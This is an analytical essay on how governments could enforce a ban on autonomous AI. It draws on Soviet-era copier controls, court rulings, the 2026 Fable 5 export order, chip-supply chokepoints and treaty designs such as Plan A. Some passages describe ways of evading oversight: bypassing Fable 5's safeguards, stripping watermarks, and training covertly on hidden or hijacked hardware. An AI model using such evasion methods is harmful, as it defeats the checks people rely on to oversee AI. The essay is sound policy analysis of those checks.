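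Western estimates of the number of personal computers in the Soviet Union in the late 1980s ranged from about 50,000 to a few hundred thousand, when the United States had tens of millions. Fear of samizdat was only one possible cause of this gap. Soviet factories made unreliable chips, had little reason to please customers, and took orders from planners who favored heavy industry and the armed forces. Western export controls also kept many good computers out. The Soviet Union lagged in large computers too, even though these belonged to institutions and no private citizen could have used one to print leaflets. Industrial weakness therefore probably explains more of the gap than information control does, though Graham's argument may well account for some of it.

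Romania's economy is even weaker evidence that the controls were costly. Câmpeanu describes food rationing, unheated hospitals and factories waiting for raw materials, but he blames oil refineries with no oil to refine, too much investment in steel, $12 billion in foreign debt and an obsession with self-sufficiency. He mentions typewriters only to show how closely the police watched people. Any economic cost of the 1983 decree would be undetectable among those failures.

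An AI ban could burden lawful users far more than the copier rules did if officials enforced it the same way. A scientist waiting for a photocopy could usually take notes by hand. A hospital that uses a permitted model to read scans, or a company that uses one to write software, would have no comparable substitute if a security office had to sign off on every new use. The total burden would depend on how many lawful users needed approval, and a rule covering every machine able to run an agent would include nearly all of them.

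### Why governments relaxed them

The Soviet controls loosened mainly because the leadership came to tolerate freer speech. From 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost* (openness) allowed newspapers and publishers to print much of what had previously circulated as samizdat, so guarding the copiers made less sense. Gorbachev also wanted to modernise the economy, and scientists pressed for more computers. After 1987, new cooperatives and joint ventures with foreign firms brought in office equipment that the security offices struggled to track. The government dropped many of its special restrictions on photocopiers in 1989.

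In August 1991, hardline officials tried to seize power and suspended most of the independent press. Their opponents distributed appeals by photocopier and fax and through Relcom, a new Soviet computer network. By then too many people had the equipment for the plotters to shut it all down in the three days before the coup collapsed.

Romania made no similar change before the revolution of December 1989. Ceaușescu's government was willing to accept a great deal of economic damage to keep political control, and it still required typewriter owners to register when it fell. Economic damage therefore does not always force an autocracy to abandon such controls. This could be an advantage under a treaty that required a state to give up profitable technology for decades, but a government might also keep intrusive measures that did little to prevent violations.

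### Whether the analogy holds for AI

Type samples helped the police because typewriters were physical objects and few enough to register, and each left its own marks on the pages it typed. Parts of the AI supply chain have some of these properties, but none has all three.

| Object of control | Few enough to register? | Physical? | Does the output identify the machine or user? |
|---|---|---|---|
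| Typewriters | Yes, with effort | Yes | Often |
| Institutional photocopiers | Yes | Yes | Mainly through the operator's log |
| Large clusters of AI chips | Yes | Yes | Only through the operator's records |
| Consumer graphics chips | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Model weights | No | No | At most they identify the model |
| Agents built on legal models | No | No | Sometimes, through accounts and network records |

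Large clusters of AI chips resemble the photocopiers more than the typewriters. They are expensive, they mostly belong to organisations, and whoever runs the building can control who uses them and record what each customer does. A treaty could therefore require governments to register the chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. But two identical chips running the same model produce indistinguishable output, so investigators cannot trace the output alone to a chip's owner in the way the Romanian police hoped to trace a leaflet.

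AI model weights are much easier to copy than samizdat. At ten pages an hour, a typist needs 30 hours to make five carbon copies of a 300-page book, and the fifth may be barely readable. A 4-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds to copy to a memory stick at 100 megabytes per second, and every copy is perfect. Anyone who passed on a typed book had to trust the recipient. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model while it was legal already has everything they need, so there is no handover for an informer to report.

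Turning a permitted model into an agent is like typing a forbidden leaflet on a registered typewriter. The authorities may have approved the machine, and the offence lies in how the owner uses it. In Romania, the police would usually learn of the offence when someone found the leaflet. An agent that only works through its owner's files leaves nothing for anyone to find. If an agent trades shares, sends messages or breaks into other computers, banks and network operators may have records that lead to an account. Investigators could use these records like a type sample, though the agent might have used a stolen account or a connection through another country.

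Developers can try to add an identifying mark to text that lacks one, and some language models can produce text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that software can recognise. The watermark would usually show which model wrote the text but not whose copy of the model was used. People who run the weights on their own computers can also generally switch the watermark off or have another model rewrite the text. Either would be much easier than replacing every letter on a typewriter before the next inspection.

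An AI ban would also differ in purpose, which makes it harder to enforce. Soviet-bloc governments were suppressing speech, while a ban on autonomous AI would be meant to prevent a physical danger. A leaflet threatened the regime only when people read it, and by then the police could usually get a copy. The Soviet Union also survived for decades while thousands of people read typed books, but fewer violations might be enough to defeat a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe.

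On the other hand, people may be more willing to help enforce a ban on autonomous AI. Many who typed samizdat thought they had a moral duty to, and their friends often protected them. People would have less reason to protect someone who ran a banned agent for money, and colleagues who thought the system was dangerous might report it without police pressure. Such reports could help democracies as much as autocracies, or more, if people trusted the authorities not to misuse them. But some programmers would regard the ban as censorship, and they would probably share model weights out of a sense of duty much like that of the samizdat typists.

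The difference in purpose might also be less clear in practice than in a treaty. Newspapers at the time described Romania's 1983 decree as aimed at danger to "public order or state security", with the police deciding who was dangerous. A ban on hazardous AI would avoid the same abuse only if someone independent of the police could check whether a confiscated computer had been running a banned agent.

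## What democracies can and cannot police at home

In a democracy, courts usually provide that independent check. They can exclude evidence, strike down a law or order officials to stop, so a democratic government would have to plan enforcement of a ban on autonomous AI around what judges are likely to allow. American and European judges have already heard cases about restrictions similar to parts of such a ban, including cases involving licences to publish software, an article about the hydrogen bomb and a treaty on chemical weapons. The American cases matter most, because the United States has the leading AI companies and protects speech more strongly than almost any other country.

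### Publishing code and methods

In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, and it counted posting a program on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program, sued. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that applying the controls to source code (the version of a program that people write and read) violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Department of Justice, *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision*, 1999).

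People still cite this ruling as proof that code is speech, but it is not binding. That September, the court's chief judge, Hug (1999), withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but a district judge ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing to sue (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

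A second encryption case is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also makes a machine do something. National security can outweigh that protection, but the government has to show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test. Its ruling on source code still stands in the four states the court covers (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee).

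In February 2026 another appeals court took a narrower view. New Jersey had made it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause held that purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the First Amendment, and that the company that published the files had not given the court enough facts to show that its code was anything more. Observers disagree about whom the ruling helps. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, from the gun-control group Everytown Law, stresses that anyone who claims code is speech now bears the burden of showing it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improves technology companies' chances, since the judges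 accepted that some code is protected. In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so they would be harder to defend as speech than Junger's teaching programs. A paper describing a better way to train a model is ordinary scientific writing, which gets much stronger protection. To block the paper, the government would need a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to impose one on newspapers that were printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

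In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. Warren reasoned that the risk that the article could help bring about a nuclear war outweighed the damage to free speech if he was wrong to block it. His order lasted about six months, until a Madison newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

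Warren's order is weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on it. Still, it suggests that a judge might block the publication of an AI method if persuaded that the method could kill millions of people. But most methods that would help someone build a banned system also improve tool AI, and the government would have to explain why this paper was so dangerous. The order also failed in practice because other people could work out the secret for themselves. AI researchers often arrive at the same idea within months of one another.

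European law gives governments more room to restrict publication. In 2012 Dutch officials made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before he published his work on a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the following year. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether publishing such work requires a licence.

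### Inspections and a treaty's reach into private homes

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for inspections under an AI treaty. It lets foreign inspectors into American chemical plants but allows a state to respect its own constitutional limits on searches. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must get an administrative warrant. A judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing, as long as officials chose the site according to a neutral plan. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, in which one state accuses another of cheating at a particular place, officials must get a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred.

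If these rules applied to AI, inspectors could easily examine a declared data centre but would find it harder to enter an unmarked warehouse. The evidence about the warehouse might come from another country's spies, who may not want an American judge to see it. Nobody knows how well challenge inspections, the procedure for such sites, work, because no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

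Congress could try to allow inspections of data centres without warrants. The Supreme Court permits this for some "closely regulated" businesses, but in 2015 it counted only four such industries in its past cases: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards.

Private homes have much stronger protection. In January 1992 federal agents pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon and detected heat from the lamps he used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001, by five votes to four, that this was a search and the agents had needed a warrant. Police would also need a warrant to scan a house for heat from AI chips.

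Another case concerned how far a treaty reaches into ordinary crime. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a friend who had had a child with Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly said the law covered purely local crimes. The other three would have gone further and limited what Congress can do under a treaty.

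*Bond* remains good law, so Congress would have to say plainly in an AI ban that it meant to punish someone for running an agent in a spare bedroom. It very likely has the power to do so. In 2005 the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit marijuana that patients grew at home for their own medical use, because home growing could affect the national market. The same reasoning could easily apply to home-made agents, which do work that people would otherwise pay for.

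### Europe's rulings on data retention

A government that wanted to find people who had downloaded a banned model might order internet companies to keep records of everyone's connections. A 2006 European Union directive took a similar approach, requiring member states to make companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in 2014. Two years later, in cases from Sweden and Britain, it ruled that member states could not pass their own laws to retain everyone's traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime.

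The court has since allowed exceptions. In 2020 it accepted general retention for a limited period when a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, provided a court or independent body can review the decision. In 2022 it still applied the main rule strictly, rejecting a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten. In 2024 it became more lenient about IP addresses. States may require companies to retain them even to investigate ordinary offences such as online copyright infringement, if the companies keep them separate from other data so that officials cannot piece together someone's private life.

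These rulings all stand. They would let a European government identify the subscriber whose IP address appeared in the records of a site that offered banned weights, but not keep a permanent log of everybody's connections in case it needed one later. The government might argue that superintelligence is a foreseeable threat to national security, and judges could well accept that for a year or two, but a ban meant to last decades would be hard to justify under an exception for temporary threats.

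### Powers democracies already use

Democracies have nonetheless accepted strict controls on some dangerous knowledge and goods. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to secrets. Congress could write a similar rule for certain AI methods. But the government relied on this law against *The Progressive*, so an AI rule would face the same uncertainty about whether the government can block publication.

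The government can also order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret. More than 6,000 such orders were in force in 2024, and breaking one can lead to two years in prison. These orders would affect few AI researchers because most publish their work or keep it inside a company without applying for a patent.

Licensing is a better basis for controlling equipment. About two million American doctors, pharmacies, factories and others are registered to handle controlled drugs, and anyone who buys commercial explosives needs a federal licence or permit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares proposed rules on AI chips with the rules on Xanax, an anxiety drug whose makers and sellers must register and submit to inspections. Doctors and patients find these rules irritating, but hardly anyone else notices them. The comparison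 works well for factories and data centres but less well for software, because someone who gives away a copy of a model, unlike a pharmacy that sells a pill, still has the original.

American banks must verify their customers' identities and report transactions that look suspicious. They and other financial businesses, such as money transmitters and casinos, filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1970s that the government could demand records of this kind and that customers had no constitutional right to keep their bank records from investigators. Congress could similarly require cloud companies to report customers who seemed to be running banned agents. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Trump administration already imposed bank-style customer checks on some chip sales in January 2026, with almost no public protest.

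Child sexual abuse images are the nearest parallel to forbidden model weights, because possessing the files is a crime even in a private home. American companies have to report any such images they find, and many search for them by comparing users' uploads with a list of digital fingerprints of known images. In 2024 they and others sent more than 20 million reports to the national clearinghouse. A similar list could identify exact copies of banned weights in online storage, but it would miss copies on memory sticks, and changing the file slightly would defeat a simple match.

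### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could take an AI model out of use. On the 12th, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for the public. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

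The US government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed this, arguing that officials had described only a narrow weakness and that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law.

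Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

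The legal basis was shaky, because neither of the two provisions cited in the letter obviously covers every foreign person in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

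It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department's rules distinguish potential access to a technology from its release. The department could reply that a foreign company might copy much of the model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though people can sometimes reverse-engineer those too. Mayer Brown adds that under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote access to software was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under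 the controls.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The episode shows that a democracy can stop a commercial service within hours when one known company runs it and decides to obey. Officials may not need an order. That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. But export law is a poor basis for a lasting ban because it restricts what foreigners receive. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a company that checked passports could have kept serving its American customers. Congress would need to pass a law to prohibit autonomous AI for Americans too.

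### From data centres to home computers

Once such a law existed, the legal difficulty would depend mainly on what the government wanted to stop.

| Banned activity in the United States | Nearest existing power | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company's large training run | Licensing of drug and explosives makers | Few, apart from warrants for some inspections |
| Selling access to a banned agent | Licensing, and reporting by banks | Proof of what the service does |
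| Releasing the weights of a new model | Export controls on software | Unclear whether weights count as speech |
| Publishing a training method | Restricted nuclear data | The rule against prior restraint |
| Keeping weights downloaded legally before the ban | Bans on possessing certain images | A warrant, based on evidence, for each home |
| Running an agent at home | Bans on home-grown drugs | The same, plus proof of how the owner used the model |

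Shutting down a training run is mostly ordinary business regulation. The company would probably sue, and might demand compensation for chips it could no longer use. But courts have long let governments prohibit dangerous uses of property without compensating the owners, and the government could ask a judge to halt the run while the case was pending.

The US government could restrict much research without limiting publication. It can stop funding the work, forbid companies from employing people to do it, and punish experiments that use more computing power than the law allows. Teaching is harder to restrict than research but easier than publication. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training or advising foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities such as petitioning the United Nations. A ban on teaching a technique to anyone would be much broader, and the judges stressed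 that people remained free to speak independently on any subject.

Police would have the most trouble reaching model weights kept in private homes. Astral Codex Ten notes that Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development, would ban the training of new open-weight models but would not search for copies that people already had. Without searches, even a ban on possession can leave a great deal in private hands. When American officials banned bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, they estimated that people owned between 280,000 and 520,000. Owners handed in fewer than 1,000 by the March 2019 deadline, although the rules also let them destroy the devices themselves. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the ban because Congress had never given officials the power to impose it, an objection that could also have defeated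 the Fable order.

Police in democracies can find home users who gather in one place online. For about two weeks in 2015, the FBI secretly ran Playpen, a site for sharing child abuse images, and used hacking software to identify visitors. One warrant led to several hundred arrests in the United States. The method might work against a forum where people swapped illegal agents, but it would not find someone who ran an old model alone.

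### Public support, courts and the press

Polls suggest many people would support a ban. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. In early 2025 a YouGov poll in Britain for ControlAI found 60% in favor of outlawing AI smarter than humans. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 63% of Americans supported such a ban.

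Two of the three poll sponsors campaign for restrictions. The questions concerned highly intelligent AI rather than autonomous AI, and they didn't mention any drawbacks of restrictions. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal may feel differently when the government takes away an agent that does their taxes, or when police ask to look through their laptop. The polls are therefore much clearer evidence of support for closing large projects than for searching homes.

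Public support could still make enforcement easier, because the state could rarely watch what people did at home and would depend on most of them obeying voluntarily. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in the 1980s and found that those who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, even after accounting for how likely they thought they were to be caught. He relied on people's own accounts of minor offences such as speeding and littering, so his findings may not apply to a programmer who thinks the ban is wrong. An autocracy can also win such support, though it would be harder to measure where people are afraid to criticise the government.

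An open press can find violators whom the police have missed. The FBI spent 17 years hunting Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs through the post. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* printed his manifesto against technology, his brother recognised the ideas and the style, and agents arrested him the following April. Newspapers can also expose companies. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, with help from former employees, that the blood-testing company Theranos was misleading people about its technology. Employees of a laboratory training a banned model could also go to the press.

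Openness also helps correct government mistakes. Bloomberg published the secret Fable letter four days after Anthropic received it, which let lawyers examine its reasoning in public. But Commerce lifted the controls after negotiating with the company, so it is unclear whether the publicity or the lawsuit made any difference. Courts would matter more to individuals wrongly accused of running an agent, since few of them could negotiate with senior officials.

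Court rules that protect defendants can also help offenders avoid conviction. In 2017 American prosecutors dropped a case against a man accused of using Playpen, a child-abuse website, because a judge would not admit the evidence unless they showed the defence how the FBI's hacking software worked. A democracy that had found a reliable way to detect illegal AI agents would face a similar choice between convicting one user and keeping its method secret, while an autocracy could usually do both.

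### Surveillance in a crisis

Legal restraints on democracies are easy to overstate, because democracies have often expanded surveillance quickly when frightened. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. That autumn the National Security Agency also began secretly collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The programme ran for almost 12 years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. An appeals court found it unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

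This is strong evidence that a democracy can watch its whole population if its leaders think the danger is great enough, but weaker evidence that such surveillance works. An official oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that let officials order searches of homes without asking a judge first. Police carried out more than 3,000 searches in the first few months, and only a handful led to terrorism investigations. If a large AI disaster caused similar fear, a democracy might search thousands of homes for illegal AI agents, much as an autocracy would.

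In February 2016, after most of these searches had taken place, France's Constitutional Council ruled that police could not copy the contents of computers during such searches without a judge's permission. Parliament restored the power in July, subject to a judge's approval. Police looking for model weights would depend on this power. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe would also have to be enforced before one happened, when judges and voters would have less reason to accept emergency measures.

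## Enforcement through chips, data centres and a few companies

A democracy faces far fewer legal obstacles to inspecting factories and data centres than to searching private homes, so several proposals rely on controlling the chips that advanced AI needs. Few companies can make these chips, and most of them end up in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. If controlling the chips were enough to enforce the ban, surveillance of citizens would give authoritarian states little advantage.

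### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

AI chip production has several chokepoints, stages with so few firms that regulating them affects everyone further along. The narrowest is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print tiny patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. It delivers about 40 to 50 a year at around $200 million each, and its engineers install and maintain them. Regulators could therefore keep a complete list of the machines, and ASML could stop supplying parts to an owner who broke the rules. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China.

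Some AI chips can be made without EUV machines. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, which Nikon and Canon in Japan also sell. This process is slower and spoils more chips. Chinese engineers have also built a prototype EUV machine, although by late 2025 it had not produced a working chip.

TSMC makes nearly all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, mostly at plants in Taiwan. Inspectors there could count wafers, the silicon discs that chips are printed on. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 1,000 missing wafers could mean up to 60,000 missing chips.

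Each chip also needs stacks of fast memory, which come almost entirely from three companies. An H100 uses five stacks. If memory makers had sold ten million stacks for H100s, regulators who could find only 1.5 million of the chips would know to look for another 500,000.

Control gets harder once the chips leave the factory. Dozens of companies build them into servers, and resellers sell the servers on. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, or 250 times the number that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

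Cloud companies can identify their customers, limit how many chips each one rents and close an account within minutes. Regulators would have to watch these companies as well as the famous AI developers, because Epoch AI points out that organisations other than those developers use much of the world's AI compute.

The largest data centres are the easiest to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use. If the trends continued, the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors, which nobody could use without the power company knowing.

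| Stage | Main firms | Location | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | License each sale, stop maintenance |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | United States, China | Require serial numbers and built-in controls |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | Count wafers, restrict customers |
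| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mainly South Korea | Compare memory sales with chip output |
| Servers and resale | Dozens | Mainly Taiwan, United States, China | Register each transfer |
| Cloud services | About a dozen large firms | Mainly United States, China | Check customers, close accounts |
| Data centres | Many owners, few very large sites | Worldwide | Inspect the site, cut its power |

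Most of the firms in the early stages are in democracies. Dutch or Taiwanese officials can refuse an export licence without watching anyone's home, so an authoritarian state has hardly any advantage at these stages.

### Chip consolidation in the MIRI draft

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would move existing clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, and the treaty's staff would track new chips from the factory.

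A treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous training run would still need a search for old chips after they had become a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips that existed when the treaty began would provide only about 4% of the total after three years. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has ten million chips or a billion.

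They also reject a voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was not declaring all its chips. They would not rely on remote checks either, because someone whose chips were in an unknown place could refuse to install the monitoring software.

At a declared facility, inspectors must first find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. In training, thousands of chips typically work on one calculation for weeks and constantly exchange results. Small groups of chips can work separately to answer users' questions. Inspectors can therefore learn a lot from the amount of traffic between chips without reading it. But the distinction has become less clear because newer training methods have models attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous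 physical access to the chips, and would develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips to reduce the need for inspections.

The limit of 16 H100s would affect far more than a few companies. Servers usually hold eight such chips, so a university department or a bank with three servers would have to move them. This would be a nuisance, but a democracy could enforce the rule with audits and fines because these organisations have addresses, accounts and lawyers. Police would still need a warrant to search a private home for chips over the limit.

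### Plan A's registers and off-switch

The other detailed design is Plan A, which a team of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The scenario describes what the team thinks governments should do. The United States and China would let companies train steadily more capable AI under a shared ceiling, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Plan A is not a ban, but its controls on chips could serve a stricter treaty.

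Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the plan, summarises the controls in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to check. They would find existing chips by looking for giant data centres and following the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates this would locate 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to secure data centres called "whitesites", where each country could inspect the other's work.

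Astral Codex Ten explains that chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would all have to register and submit to inspections, and that buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Any data centre that trained AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove what code it was running.

The 98.5% figure is a projection, and much of the technology behind the plan is unfinished. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is less confident, citing the project's own assessment that many essential systems do not yet exist. Core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track. The critique also disputes the claim that neither country would need to trust the other, because each would still have to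 trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips in the whitesites at any time. For example, each chip could check for a permit that expires every few days and needs both an American and a Chinese digital signature. If either government stopped signing, the chips would stop working. Until that was ready, the two countries would use cruder switches. They might also put new data centres in third countries, such as Mongolia and Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

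The off-switch would make violations easy to punish, but using it would do enormous damage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that each country could cripple the other's economy and that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that happens. A country that depended less on AI might even gain by shutting everything down. In comments reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, sees an advantage in a switch that stops everyone, because nobody can use it to cut off only the people they dislike. But a government enforcing the ban at home would need a switch that could stop one offender at a time, and it could also use that switch against a newspaper or an opposition party.

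### The American rules of January 2026

American export law already includes some similar checks. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it would now consider each application on its merits. The new policy covered chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, and exporters had to meet several conditions:

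- A laboratory independent of the seller had to test the chips in the United States to confirm their performance.
- The Chinese buyer had to have adequate security and check who would use the chips, including over the internet.
- The computing power of a product sold to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers.
- The exporter had to certify that the sales would not cause shortages for buyers in the United States.

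Astral Codex Ten lists another condition, that buyers promise to tell the US government if they disclose the weights of models trained on the chips.

Alexander uses these rules to argue that people accept strict chip controls when they don't come from an ambitious plan to save the world. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the rules applied to exports. An American company that bought H200s for a data centre in Ohio did not have to register or admit an inspector. The lack of protest is therefore weak evidence of how Americans would react to such requirements at home. The rules are better evidence that governments consider such testing and customer checks practical.

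### Alexander's comparison with drug licensing

Alexander distinguishes the harm a rule does directly from the harm done by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine stops people from having cocaine, but enforcing it has led to unannounced police raids, street searches and violent cartels. He expects chip rules to do little harm of either kind because inspectors would deal with a few big companies.

His main comparison is Xanax, which costs only $14 for a month's supply despite its licensing rules. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% every year. He also estimates that the regulatory burden on the chip industry would rise from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th. This is a compromise between guesses. His own was a rise from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said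 from the 20th to the 95th.

Drug licensing also shows that registering a product does not prevent its misuse. Between 2006 and 2012, licensed companies shipped some 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills within the United States and reported the shipments to a federal database. Yet officials were slow to act on suspicious orders, and opioid deaths continued to rise. AI chips would be easier to track because there are far fewer of them and each costs as much as a car. But regulators would still have to tell legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same product.

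Alexander gives two figures to show why governments would not need to register phones and laptops. One is Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He doesn't give the calculation, but a rough check suggests the figure is reasonable. A common estimate for training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the world has 7.5 billion devices that average two trillion operations per second, 0.4% of them could complete that run in 100 days by working together perfectly. Scattered devices would spend most of their time waiting for one another. If they wasted 92% to 96% of their capacity, the run would need 5% to 10% of the world's devices.

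Alexander also says that the largest successful "decentralised" training run, with chips in separate places, has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Alexander cites no source for this either, but it roughly matches public information. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on chips in several countries. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.01% of Grok 4's estimated training compute, and later runs have been larger. As Alexander notes, the record run also used specialised AI chips, which a treaty could track.

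These figures are much less reassuring under a strict treaty, because both compare an evader's resources with those used at the frontier. A run at 0.1% of Grok 4's scale would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the limit Scher and colleagues propose and 50 times the level above which they would require approval. With the same waste as before, a run at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need between 750,000 and 1.5 million ordinary devices, far fewer than a tenth of the world's total. Criminals have secretly taken over networks of that size, though coordinating so many phones and laptops to train a model would be extremely difficult.

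### Who reads the AI traffic

Inspectors can look for a large training run without learning much about a data centre's customers. To find a banned agent, they would need to know what those customers were doing, so control of data centres could become surveillance of the people who use them.

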